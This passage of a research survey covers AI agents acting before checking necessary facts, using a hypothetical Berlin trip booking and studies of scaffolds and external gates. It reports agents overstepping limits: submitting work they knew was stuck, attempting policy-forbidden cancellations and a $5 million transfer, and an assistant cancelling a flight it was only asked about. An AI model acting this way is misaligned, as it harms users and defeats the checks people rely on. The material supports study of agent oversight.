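Only the user can tell the agent some things, such as whether a weekend in June would be acceptable. Asking takes up the user's time, so it needs a stronger reason than a lookup does. If that time is worth €0.50, the same rule justifies asking about the non-refundable hotel but not about the refundable booking. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, objected to the idea that models should have asked for details about the car wash: "That would get annoying really quickly."

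Students who used a general-purpose agent in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) seem to have had similar priorities. They wanted confirmation before an action that was irreversible and visible to other people, but wanted it much less for a task the researchers presented as having the highest stakes. The tasks differed in several ways, so the study can't show which difference mattered. Confirmation can also improve the user's decision. *When Friction Helps* (2026) reports that people made better choices when they had to confirm a blockchain transaction just before it became final.

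*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell when to ask for missing information. It uses 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five necessary facts removed or obscured. Agents couldn't find these facts by searching, but they could ask a simulated colleague. They solved 75–89% of the tasks when given all the facts in advance, but only 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask.

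The drop is partly a result of the scoring, because missing a single fact was enough to fail a task. An agent with an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 13% of the time. A second measure, Ask-F1, gives credit for partial success and penalizes excessive questions. It combines the share of questions that were relevant, $P$, with the share of gaps that the agent resolved, $Q$:

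$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}.$$

An agent that asked 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps would score only 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the database tasks, at 57.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored 32.1% because it rarely asked questions.

These agents weren't simply trying to spare the colleague's time. Trinh and colleagues report that in 45% of one class of Claude's failures, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. They also trained a smaller model with a reward for relevant questions and a penalty for irrelevant ones. It got better at both asking questions and completing the tasks, so the poor results don't reflect a fixed limit on what models can learn.

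Timing matters too. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at different points in the run. For one set of tasks, the table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the agent received the information | Unclear goal | Unspecified data source |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 80% | 57% |
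| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal lost most of its value almost immediately, because everything the agent did depended on the goal. Information about a data source stayed useful for longer, although providing it near the end seems to have been worse than never providing it. Each group had at most 28 combinations of task and model, so differences of a few points mean little.

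When agents could choose whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. For the user in Cologne, a question about June is nearly useless unless the agent asks it before paying for March.

### Checks that could not find anything

If agents skipped checks to save money, they should also avoid checks that can't reveal anything. In Yin (2026), *Redundant Checks Before Action*, a model had to open a door with one of several keys, and the prompt listed which one worked. The model could inspect a key first, but according to the instructions this would only repeat information in the prompt, so $d$ was zero. It inspected a key anyway in 14 of 48 sessions. In at least three of those, it had already named the right key.

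Yin then added an unrelated exchange before the task, in which the user said that penguins are birds and the assistant acknowledged it. The number of sessions with an inspection fell from 14 to zero. In another experiment, the model inspected a key first in nine of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was listed first in the menu, and in one of 12 when it was listed second. Neither the added exchange nor the menu order changes the value of a check. The experiments used a single DeepSeek model with reasoning turned off, and in several other versions of the task the model never inspected anything, so the effects may not be the same size in other agents.

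Agents also check too much in real work. *CARE-PO* (2026) uses the term over-verification for when an agent keeps confirming a fact after it has enough information to finish. According to *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), runs with a lot of redundant verification made 2.5 times as many tool calls as clean runs and took three times as long, but didn't succeed more often. Harder tasks may have caused some of the extra checking.

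Agents can recognize a useless source and still go back to it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that kept failing. The agents judged its results useless 97–100% of the time, but most rarely stopped because of that. Stating a cost for each call in the prompt had at most a partial effect.

An agent can check about the right amount and still make poor choices about what to check. In the experiment by Wu, Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of the questions, but its score stayed at 0.85. A policy chosen with hindsight would have searched on 39% and raised the score to 0.94. No agent could match that policy, but the lack of any gain suggests that GPT-5.5 often searched for the wrong things.

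### Whether agents check more when more is at stake

An agent that weighed the consequences would become more careful as $L$ rises. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with exam questions. As in the scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose, models lost points for a wrong answer but not for declining. Under this scoring, a model should answer only if it is at least 9% confident when the penalty is 0.1 points, and at least 99% confident when the penalty is 100 points. Across this range, the models answered almost every question. Applying the rule to their own stated confidence would have reduced their losses substantially, so they had useful information and didn't act on it. However, the models couldn't look anything up, whereas an agent can check before making a booking.

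AgentAbstain comes closer to real bookings. Its agents were no more careful before changing something than before writing a report. Liu and colleagues also describe three models that tried to transfer $5 million when they should have held back, and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

Zhao and colleagues tested a low-effort check before an irreversible action. An agent had to act on one of two records that matched a name, for example by canceling a reservation for Sophia Silva. The researchers varied what the search showed. The newest models in the table are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

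| What the search showed | 36 earlier agents acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Most of the earlier agents fail the cost test badly. With two matching reservations, the chance of canceling the wrong one is about one-half, so a question costing €0.50 is worthwhile even if the mistake would cost only €5. These agents still acted in more than half the runs in which the search told them that there were two. (One of the 36 didn't run the version with the note.)

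The newest models did much better. Whenever they saw a count of two, they opened the other record and then held back, but they did this only when something on the screen pointed to a problem. The Berlin agent's train and hotel searches contain no such sign, so these results don't show that the newest models would open the museum's page before paying.

Agents do respond to reversibility, as the fourth explanation predicts. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier agents a way to undo the action, those that had been holding back acted more often. This would be sensible if they then told the user about the second record in time to undo a mistake. But of the 12 agents that acted after seeing the count, 11 told the user in time in at most half of those runs.

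Part of the difficulty may be that agents don't know the probabilities. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B a game in which one of three boxes held a prize. The model could choose a box immediately or open boxes to check them first, which reduced the value of the prize. It followed the best strategy 23% of the time without knowing how likely each box was to hold the prize, and 94% of the time when the prompt gave the probabilities. The comparison favors the prompt with probabilities, since nobody could work out the best strategy without them. But it still shows that even a small model can judge whether a check is worth a smaller prize when it knows the probabilities.

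An agent booking a hotel has to think of the condition and then estimate $p$ itself. This limits how much of the Berlin failure the fourth explanation can cover. With a loss of €288 and the same $d$ and $c$ as before, a check pays for itself if the chance of closure is above about 1 in 2,600. An agent that had considered the question could hardly put the chance that low for a museum that closed for renovation in 2023. Although an agent can't afford to check everything, cost doesn't explain why it would skip a ten-cent lookup before a large payment it can't reverse.

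Skipping the lookup might make sense for the company running the assistant but not for the user. The company may pay for each lookup, while the user pays for the wasted hotel room. If the company penalizes long runs in training or limits the number of calls to save money, its agents may skip checks that users would gladly pay for. Such cases would fall under the third explanation, since the agent would be following the incentives in its training and harness.

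## What the remedies show about the cause

Developers have tried to stop agents from acting too soon by using a stronger model, adding a scaffold, or adding an outside gate. A scaffold is extra instructions and steps that steer the model's work, such as a stage for gathering information. An outside gate is a component separate from the acting model that blocks a consequential action until its preconditions are on record. If one of these would have stopped the Berlin agent from paying for a weekend when the museum is closed, that is a clue to why it paid, because the four explanations, in their simplest forms, predict different results.

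| Explanation | Stronger model | Scaffold that tells the agent to seek information | Outside gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks a working model of the world | Checks more | Little gain, because the agent doesn't know what to look for | Stops bad actions, but helps the agent succeed only if it names the missing fact |
| The agent has the knowledge but doesn't use it | Better task scores, but the gap remains | Large gain | Large gain |
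| Training taught the agent to finish | No more checking unless the training changes | Small gain, because the agent still hurries to the end | Large gain, because the agent can't finish without the check |
| Skipping the check was reasonable | Skips mostly useless checks | More checks, no more success | Higher cost, no more success |

### Do stronger models check more?

The cleanest test would give several generations of one model the same tasks and count the checks they make before acting. SafeActBench includes only one generation from each family, but it allows a comparison between families because Lin and colleagues ran all five models in the same harness, Inspect. The last column counts only single-action episodes in which the agent attempted an action.

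| Model in Inspect | Success on all cases | Acted before finishing its checks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 63.9% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.4% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.0% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.5% | 39.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.0% | 46.3% |

A model's overall success rate doesn't reliably indicate how often it acts early. GPT-5.6's success rate was 20 percentage points higher than GLM's, but it acted early slightly more often. DeepSeek had a lower success rate than Claude or GPT-5.6 but acted early less often than either.

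Two tests covered earlier compare older models with newer ones. In Zhao and colleagues' test with two matching records, the newest models of late 2026 were much better than earlier ones at following up a sign of trouble, but they still acted almost every time when nothing on the screen suggested a problem. AgentAbstain found no common trend, since newer models held back more reliably in some model families and less reliably in others.

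Models also differ widely on a single simple check. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026), five models served simulated bank customers and had to verify each customer's identity before changing any record. With the necessary documents in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made a change before verifying the customer in 41.7% of tasks, while the other four models did so in about 10% or fewer. One of those four, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, completed only slightly more tasks than Haiku (28.1% against 25.0%), so its better record on this check didn't come from being much better at the job.

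Coding agents already almost always check their work after finishing it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work by typing commands and found that they tested their finished solutions 99.5% of the time. When a test correctly exposed a mistake, the agents fixed it in only 49.4% of cases on average. This repair rate varied from 23.7% to 75.7% between models, and its correlation with final accuracy was 0.98. All ten agents nearly always ran a check, so the stronger ones did better largely because they repaired more mistakes. A faulty program can still be fixed after testing, but the Berlin agent needs to check before it pays.

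Experience can make an agent check less. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents without a record of an earlier task often wrote, before making their first change, that they would read the documentation. Agents with such a record tended to refer to the earlier task instead, and did so as often when the record was out of date as when it was valid. One GLM agent found that the current documentation no longer listed a field it planned to use, but kept the field because the tool had accepted it before. The same models checked more when they had no past success to copy, so they were capable of checking.

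### Telling the agent to test its assumptions

The instructions and longer reasoning described in earlier sections had little effect or made models overcautious. A scaffold can go further by giving the search for information its own stage. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, built one called InfoSeeker. The model first reviews what has happened and plans actions whose only purpose is to test its assumptions. After carrying them out, it summarizes what it learned and writes a plan for the task itself. If the plan fails, the cycle starts again.

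In one test, a robot arm always stops a fixed distance from where the agent sends it. An ordinary agent keeps adjusting its route to the target. InfoSeeker sends the arm to several places, compares the commands with the positions the arm reaches, and works out the error. The table gives success rates for this and other tasks with a hidden problem. "Best other" is the best result among four existing planning methods.

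| Hidden problem | Gemini 2.0 Flash: best other | Gemini 2.0 Flash: InfoSeeker | GPT-4o: best other | GPT-4o: InfoSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm stops off target | 6% | 80% | 12% | 22% |
| Direction commands reversed | 18% | 46% | 8% | 44% |
| Paint tubes mislabeled | 6% | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| Mixing container already dirty | 60% | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| Inventory unknown, one stack of blocks | 22% | 62% | 20% | 34% |
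| Inventory unknown, several stacks | 36% | 34% | 50% | 26% |

Fang and Ke's headline gain of 74 points comes from the robot arm task with Gemini. With GPT-4o, the gain on the same task was only 10 points. The first block-stacking task is closer to the Berlin trip, because the agent has to check one hidden thing before it makes a plan. InfoSeeker helped both models on that task, but it did no better than existing methods when the stacking itself was harder.

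These results count against the idea that the models lacked a usable representation of their surroundings. InfoSeeker gave them a procedure but no extra facts about the hidden problem, and they still often found the problem. However, both models are old, and a robot loses almost nothing by making a test movement. An agent can check a museum's website just as easily, but it can't book a non-refundable room as a test.

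#### Comparing results with expectations

*As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes another scaffold, called expectation-observation consistency verification (EOCV). The model writes up to five actions at once, with a short description of the result it predicts for each. The software carries them out one by one and compares each prediction with what happens. If they differ too much, it discards the remaining actions and prompts the model for a new plan.

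EOCV's main benefit is lower cost. On three tests with household and science tasks, it used 29–35% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) than an agent that chose one action at a time. Its average scores stayed within one point of that agent's. Writing several actions at once without comparing the results was cheaper still but lowered scores by 5 to 10 points.

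EOCV wouldn't have saved the Berlin trip, because the agent would have expected a confirmed room and received one, so the two would have matched. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an outcome matching the agent's expectation doesn't make its strategy correct or prevent irreversible errors. A more useful expectation would be that the user can enter the museum on March 13, which the agent could test before paying.

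#### Naming the check, and choosing when to make it

A scaffold can also specify which check the agent should make. Lim and colleagues gave their bank agents written guides to the job, including the rule about verifying customers. When the documents were supplied, Haiku made an unverified change in 15.6% of tasks, down from 41.7% without the guides, but its success rate also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%. When the agents had to search for the documents themselves, the guides reduced unverified changes by Haiku and Qwen3.5-Flash without lowering either model's success rate. The guides made no clear difference to the models that already followed the rule.

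The drop in Haiku's success suggests that adding instructions everywhere can do harm. In *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, Chen, Liu and Yu (2026) added a review before each change only when a customer's request had become complicated, such as a request for an exchange if the item was in stock and a refund otherwise. In a simulated shop, this made agents more reliable on the complicated requests in all three setups tested, but results over all requests were mixed. This is roughly what one would expect if only some checks do more good than harm, although the researchers identified the complicated requests from how an ordinary agent had handled them.

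### How a gate would hold the Berlin booking

A scaffold leaves the decision to the model, which can read the guidance and pay anyway. A gate stands between the model's request and the booking system. The gate in the following example is invented, but it has the same parts as the ones researchers have tested.

| Part of the gate | At step 3 of the Berlin run |
|---|---|
| Proposed call | Book the room for March 12–14, 2027, at €210, non-refundable |
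| Preconditions | Room free on both nights; price still €210; museum open on March 13 |
| Observed so far | Room free at €210, according to the hotel search in step 2 |
| Missing | Any record that the museum is open on March 13 |
| Message returned to the agent | Booking held. Look up whether the Pergamonmuseum is open on March 13, 2027, before trying again. |

If $R(a)$ is the set of facts that action $a$ requires, the gate computes the missing ones,

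$$U(a) = \{\, r \in R(a) : r \text{ is not on record} \,\},$$

and lets the action through only when $U(a)$ is empty. This enforces the definition of a supported action that Lin and colleagues use for scoring. After the message, the agent opens the museum's page and finds that the building is closed until June 4. The precondition is now known to be false, so the March booking stays blocked and the agent can offer the user a weekend in June.

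A gate can also block an action that conflicts with a fact the agent has read and ignored. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a simulated airline customer insisted on canceling a flight. The agent looked up the reservation, a basic economy ticket without insurance, booked more than 24 hours earlier. The airline's policy ruled out canceling it, but the agent tried to cancel it anyway. The gate compared the call with the stored reservation, blocked it and returned the reason, and the agent then explained the policy to the customer.

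In another run, a shop's agent promised to refund $989.70 to a credit card, though the customer had paid with a gift card. The gate blocked the refund and returned a message with the permitted destination, and the agent sent the money there once the customer agreed. The message mattered as much as the block because it showed the agent how to finish the task properly.

### What gates gain and what they cost

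LedgerAgent keeps a structured record of everything the agent has looked up, shows it to the model at every turn, and checks each proposed change against human-written rules. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ECLoop, which has a language model write the preconditions for each task. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) introduces BLACKSWAN, which looks for evidence that an action is wrong. Lim and colleagues tested a gate with one rule, which blocked every change to a bank record until the agent had verified the customer.

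| Gate | Task and model | Success without gate | Success with gate | Cost compared with no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLoop | Code repair, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | 10% lower |
| ECLoop | Code repair, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | 6% lower |
| LedgerAgent | Retail service, MiniMax-M2.5 | 33.6% | 58.1% | No extra model calls |
| LedgerAgent | Telecom service, MiniMax-M2.5 | 81.8% | 74.8% | No extra model calls |
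| BLACKSWAN | Hard AppWorld tasks, Qwen3.5-27B | 58.4% | 84.7% | 1.5–9.4 times as high, across three models |
| Identity rule | Bank service, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.2% | 49.0% | 2.5 times as high |

#### Coding agents that have to look first

Before a coding agent starts work, ECLoop's language model reads the bug report and lists what the agent should examine before it edits or submits anything. One condition might be to read the functions that depend on the one it wants to change. An ordinary program then tracks the agent's commands and ticks off each condition as it is met. The agent sees the remaining conditions as it works, and a gate holds any edit whose own conditions are unmet. After three holds on the same edit, the gate lets it through and records the unmet conditions.

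Agents with ECLoop solved more tasks and used fewer tokens in all four combinations of model and harness that Xu and colleagues tested. With GPT-5-mini in the simpler harness, the gate led to 68 new successes and nine new failures among 500 tasks. Skipping those checks had therefore not saved tokens, because the agents had used more on work that started from a wrong edit.

ECLoop was also tested with parts removed, using GPT-5-mini on 100 of the tasks. The full system solved 68. It solved 58 when the agent still saw the missing conditions but the gate no longer blocked anything, and 63 when the gate worked but the agent didn't see the conditions in advance. Differences of this size on 100 tasks could partly be chance, but they suggest that information alone doesn't give the full benefit. An existing method in which the model instead criticizes and revises its finished solution lowered success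 by 1.4 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.8 for MiniMax.

#### A record may help as much as a block

LedgerAgent improved success on airline and retail tasks with every model for which Uddin and colleagues give figures. On telecom tasks, all three models tested succeeded less often on a single attempt, though two became more consistent, succeeding more often on all four attempts at the same task.

The gate may not account for all of the improvement. LedgerAgent had no gate rules for its fourth area, remote healthcare, yet single-attempt success there still rose by 7.5 to 10 points. That gain can only have come from the record of past lookups. The record may also account for much of the gain in the other areas, because it puts facts the agent has already found where the model can easily use them.

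Uddin and colleagues also compare two generations of one model family, which is rare. On airline and retail tasks, LedgerAgent raised average single-attempt success by 12.2 points for GPT-4.1 and by 15.5 points for the newer GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 already did this checking on its own, LedgerAgent should have helped it less. Neither model is current, so the benefit may be smaller for today's models.

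#### Looking for evidence against an action

When the agent proposes a change, BLACKSWAN pauses it and has the same model state what the action should achieve. Before looking anything up, the model writes its own list of specific ways it could be wrong, instead of working from preconditions that someone else prepared. It then tests each suspicion with read-only calls. If it confirms even one, the software stops the action and the agent must propose another. For the Berlin room, the model might write that the museum could be closed that weekend, and would then have to check.

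Oh and colleagues explain why a search for supporting evidence can miss such problems. Suppose a user wants to split a dinner bill among the guests. An agent can confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who canceled by message, because it never looked for the message.

To see what made the difference, the researchers varied the question and when the model had to commit to its answers. The figures are success rates on hard AppWorld tasks without extended reasoning.

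| Question for the model | Answers written before looking | Answers formed while looking |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must hold for this action? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for objections helped only when the model wrote them down first. The researchers suspect that otherwise a model tends to raise concerns it expects to settle easily. Listing preconditions in advance also helped, but less.

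BLACKSWAN is partly a scaffold, since it uses the acting model for everything except the hold itself. This helps identify the cause of premature commitment. The model receives no facts or rules from outside the task, so the improvement must come from better use of what it knows and can look up. BLACKSWAN without extended reasoning also outperformed the competing methods with it.

The gain varied by model. BLACKSWAN removed 63% of Qwen3.5-27B's failures on the hard tasks, but only 18% of the failures of the much smaller Qwen3-4B, whose success rate rose from 12.2% to 27.6%. A weak model may not know enough to suspect the right problem, so a lack of knowledge could still explain many of its failures. The success rate of the strongest model tested, GLM-5.3-Flash, rose from 77.5% to 83.5%.

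The comparison with rival methods needs some caution. The closest competitor was ACCORD, a gate by Jiang and colleagues, whose study of overlooked information appeared earlier. Its software was not public, so Oh and colleagues rebuilt it, and their copy scored 6 points lower on the hard tasks than the originally reported score. BLACKSWAN still beat that reported score by about 15 points. It also rejected 54% of the actions it examined.

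#### Where to put the rule

The bank gate was designed to stop the agent from making changes before it had verified the customer, and none of the 467 changes went through unverified. An agent without the gate made an unverified change in 4.3% of tasks. The success rate rose by only 2.8 points with the gate, which could easily be chance on fewer than 100 tasks.

Lim and colleagues had first tried to enforce the same rule by dividing each conversation into phases and allowing changes only in the later ones. The software sometimes misidentified the phase, so unverified changes still occurred in 4.4% of tasks, and the success rate fell from 46.2% to 20.0%. Attaching the rule to the action itself removes the need to guess what the agent is doing.

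### Kambhampati's external verifiers

These gates resemble "LLM-Modulo", which Kambhampati proposed in the 2023 column in Communications of the ACM. A language model suggests a plan, and an external verifier tests it against a description of the available actions, their preconditions and their effects. If a step would fail, the verifier reports the problem to the model, which tries again. Only the verifier can approve the plan. Human experts can act as the verifier where no suitable program exists.

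The model can also help write the description, which once required specialists called knowledge engineers. People would correct the description, and a conventional planner could then use it without further supervision. Any guarantee would depend on the description being correct.

A verifier that examines a whole plan can catch problems that a gate examining one call would miss. In the simple planning model of the Berlin trip, the visit requires the museum to be open, while the hotel booking requires only a free room and enough money. A gate that used those preconditions would allow the booking, but a plan verifier would detect that the later visit can't take place and reject the plan before the agent paid for anything. The gate in the Berlin example works only because its author made the museum being open a precondition of the booking.

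Self-review did poorly in Xu and colleagues' experiment, which fits Kambhampati's doubts about self-criticism. BLACKSWAN's results fit those doubts less well, since the same model proposes and tests each action. But BLACKSWAN also makes the model settle its suspicions with evidence from the environment, not just think again. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives a similar account of how a model can usefully check its own work. The model has the same tools when doing the work and when checking it, but as a checker it can concentrate on one claim and look up whatever is relevant to it.

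### What gates miss

Someone or something has to supply the preconditions that the gate checks. LedgerAgent uses 28 handwritten rules for airline, retail and telecom tasks. Such rules work well for recurring conditions, like whether an order belongs to the customer. But if nobody has written a rule about rail strikes, the gate will allow a train booking on a strike day. LedgerAgent also doesn't normally treat a missing fact as a violation unless a rule requires evidence of it.

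Generating the list for each task avoids this work but brings back the original problem. Xu and colleagues warn that ECLoop may leave out conditions when a bug report is vague, and that the list writer may miss the same conditions as the agent because both are the same model. If the model leaves the museum's opening dates off the list, the gate will approve the Berlin booking and the record will look complete.

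Translating a known requirement into a form software can enforce is also hard. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of ways to specify and enforce safe behavior. In one test, language models translated plain English into PDDL, the notation the planners use, and only 24.8–34.2% of the translations preserved the meaning. If a rule is mistranslated, a gate may reliably enforce the wrong condition.

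Even a good rule may establish only that the agent looked. ECLoop can detect that an agent opened a file, but the agent may still misunderstand it. Similarly, an agent that mistakes Panorama building tickets for museum tickets could satisfy a badly written rule. The record can also go out of date, so the rule has to specify how recent the lookup must be.

#### Stopping an action doesn't finish the task

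After the gate blocks the March booking, the agent still has to arrange a different trip or explain the problem to the user, and agents often fail at this step. In the failed LedgerAgent runs that Uddin and colleagues examined, 70.3% of the errors were required actions that the agent never took. Many agents looked up the right records, met an obstacle such as a payment restriction, and transferred the customer to a human even though the policy allowed another solution.

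Dantas and colleagues cite a more extreme result from customer-service tasks in τ-Bench, where safeguards stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. The reviewers call this loss the "verifier tax" and rate their certainty in the finding as very low because it comes from a single study.

The result means that the share of bad actions blocked is a poor measure of success. A gate that refused every booking would score 100% on that measure, but no user would get a trip. The result doesn't mean that gates usually ruin an agent's work, as ECLoop and the bank gate show.

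### Which predictions held

These results are hardest to reconcile with a complete lack of a world model, because InfoSeeker and BLACKSWAN helped models find problems without telling them what the problems were. A weaker version of that explanation, in which an agent can think of a closure but doesn't keep the possibility in mind, fits much better. So does the knowing-doing gap, which predicted large gains from both scaffolds and gates. For a fact the agent hasn't looked up yet, these last two explanations are almost the same.

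The prediction that gates would only add cost was clearly wrong for coding agents, which became both cheaper and more successful. It held up better for the bank gate, which more than doubled the cost without clearly improving success, though the gate did protect customers from unverified changes. Chen and colleagues' mixed results also support the idea that some extra checks aren't worthwhile. Reasonable economy can explain why agents skip some checks, but not why coding agents skipped checks when doing so made their work longer and less successful.

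These experiments can't show whether training agents to finish tasks caused the failure, because none of them changed how the agent was trained. That explanation fits the drop in ECLoop's success when the agent could see the missing conditions but nothing stopped it from going ahead. It also fits the occasional agents that kept proposing a blocked edit until the gate's limit of three holds ran out. But an agent that failed to use the list could have behaved the same way.

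### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could test the remaining explanations with copies of one open model saved before and after it learned to work as an agent. Each copy would make the same simulated bookings, with a relevant closure in a known share of cases. Just before the first payment, the harness would do one of the following:

- Let the agent continue as usual.
- Pause it with a neutral message.
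- Ask what could make the booking useless, but leave it free to pay.
- Hold the payment until the agent has looked up the opening dates.

The main measure would be whether the agent looks up the dates before it first tries to pay or, after an intervention, before it tries again. If the agent hasn't thought of a closure, the question should lead to many more lookups than the neutral pause. If it names the possible closure and pays anyway, it is failing to act on what it knows, which a reminder can't fix. And if the later copy pays despite naming the closure much more often than the earlier one, agent training has probably made the problem worse.

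The researchers could test the reward itself by adding the two-copy comparison described earlier. They would reward one copy for any confirmed booking, and the other only for a booking that serves its purpose or for a justified decision not to book.

The experiment should also vary the price of the room and the share of venues that are closed, and tell the agent both. An agent that skips checks for good reasons should look up the dates more often as either number rises. Reliably detecting an increase in lookups from 40% to 50% would take about 385 runs per condition, which is easily feasible with a simulated booking site and a small open model.

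## What this means for people who rely on deployed assistants

People who use an assistant can't retrain it, and few can add their own check on its actions. They depend on its developer to decide when it must stop and ask. By late 2026, the large providers had adopted much the same rule, that an assistant may search and compare on its own but should ask before it books or pays. This gives the user in Cologne one chance to stop the Berlin booking, provided they can see what is wrong with it.

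### What assistants may do alone

According to *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier assistant and directs users to ChatGPT Work for longer tasks. ChatGPT Work has a browser that runs on a remote computer and continues after the user closes the conversation. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* described a browser that couldn't sign in to a website or pay for anything. By November, OpenAI had added both abilities on supported sites and promised that ChatGPT would ask in chat before confirming a booking or making a payment. Permission to visit a hotel's website doesn't count as permission to book a room.

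Other companies draw the line in similar places:

| Product | What it does alone | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work's browser | Searches, compares and fills in forms | Approves bookings and payments |
| Gemini Spark | Works in the background, on a schedule if asked | Approves each browsing task, then purchases and web forms |
| Gemini in some Android apps | Works through the app's screens | Completes the last step, such as placing an order |
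| Hotel booking in Google's AI Mode | Finds and compares hotels | Picks the room, reviews the cancellation policy and pays |
| Stripe's payments for agents | Requests money for a purchase | Approves each request |

The companies say much less about canceling. OpenAI's rule covers anything that is hard to reverse, and Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* covers changes to the user's data. Both should include canceling a flight, but neither company gives that as an example. Holding a table or a room is also riskier than it sounds, since some restaurants charge people who don't turn up.

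These are descriptions of how the products should behave, and the companies don't publish how often the products behave that way. Google warns that a user who is offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop an unintended action. Spark isn't available in the European Economic Area, so the user in Cologne would need another assistant. According to Google's description of the agent in its Chrome browser, quoted by 9to5Google, software checks the address against a fixed list before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking. Before a purchase, the agent "will try to pause". The first safeguard runs outside the model, while the second seems to depend on the model recognizing that it is about to buy something.

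In the Android apps, by contrast, the user makes the final tap, according to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*. The user also makes the final tap in AI Mode's hotel booking, which Byers (2026) announced for users in the United States in *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*.

Some of these limits may loosen. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent can pay without asking again. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa's arrangement with OpenAI also includes spending limits and approvals. A €300 spending limit would have allowed both Berlin purchases.

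Travel companies have taken opposite approaches to AI agents. Booking.com launched Lola in September, an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, 2026). Two months later, United Airlines banned AI agents from booking flights for its customers (Stoltz, *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, 2026). Agents also can't change reservations, but they may still search for United flights (Dundas, *United to AI Booking Bots*). United was reportedly concerned that unauthorized assistants could make unwanted purchases, change reservations or spend a traveler's miles (Grace L., *AI Flight Bookings*, 2026).

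### Bad advice and completed mistakes

In most of the reported cases involving closed places, the assistant gave bad advice that the person could still check before paying. These cases include the closed attractions in SEO Travel's itineraries, the Paris restaurant that ChatGPT still described as open, and the places suggested to Wolk. SEO Travel is a marketing agency for travel companies and benefits from the publicity, so its figure is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Surveys by travel sellers have the same weakness.

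Shopping assistants have had a similar problem with stock. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* describes an AI checkout service that showed shoppers out-of-stock items. Showing an unavailable item is less serious than charging for it.

Completed mistakes are fewer, and their details are less certain. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) collects complaints about Instinct, an assistant that people text and connect to their credit card, email and passwords. One user reportedly asked for a flight's cancellation terms, and Instinct canceled the flight before showing the cost. Another user paid a $200 fee for a restaurant reservation they had never authorized.

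The canceled flight is a nearly pure case of premature commitment, because the user had asked only for the check. The restaurant booking is a different failure, because checking that the restaurant was open would not have helped a user who didn't want a table.

According to *Airline's AI rebooks passengers without asking* (Gatemand, 2026), an automated rebooking system at American Airlines moved passengers off flights they could still have caught, with no human checking its decisions. Here the unmet precondition was that the passenger would miss the flight. The system may not use a language model, so the case is better evidence of the risk of automating such decisions than of the causes discussed in earlier sections.

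None of these completed mistakes involved a closed venue. They also can't show how often assistants make mistakes, since people who get the table they wanted rarely post about it. Someone who finds a museum closed may not blame the assistant, especially if it made the booking months earlier.

### Why a high average can mislead

An assistant that makes most of the necessary checks can still leave something unchecked on most trips. Suppose the Berlin weekend depends on three facts: the museum is open, the trains are running and the hotel isn't closed for building work. If the agent makes each check with probability $p$, and the checks are independent, the probability that it makes all $n$ of them is

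$$P(\text{all checks made}) = p^n.$$

If the checks are independent, an agent that gets each one right 60% of the time will get three out of three right on only $0.6^3 \approx 22\%$ of trips. Even an agent that seems very careful, with ten checks at 95% each, would miss something on about four trips in ten, since $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$.

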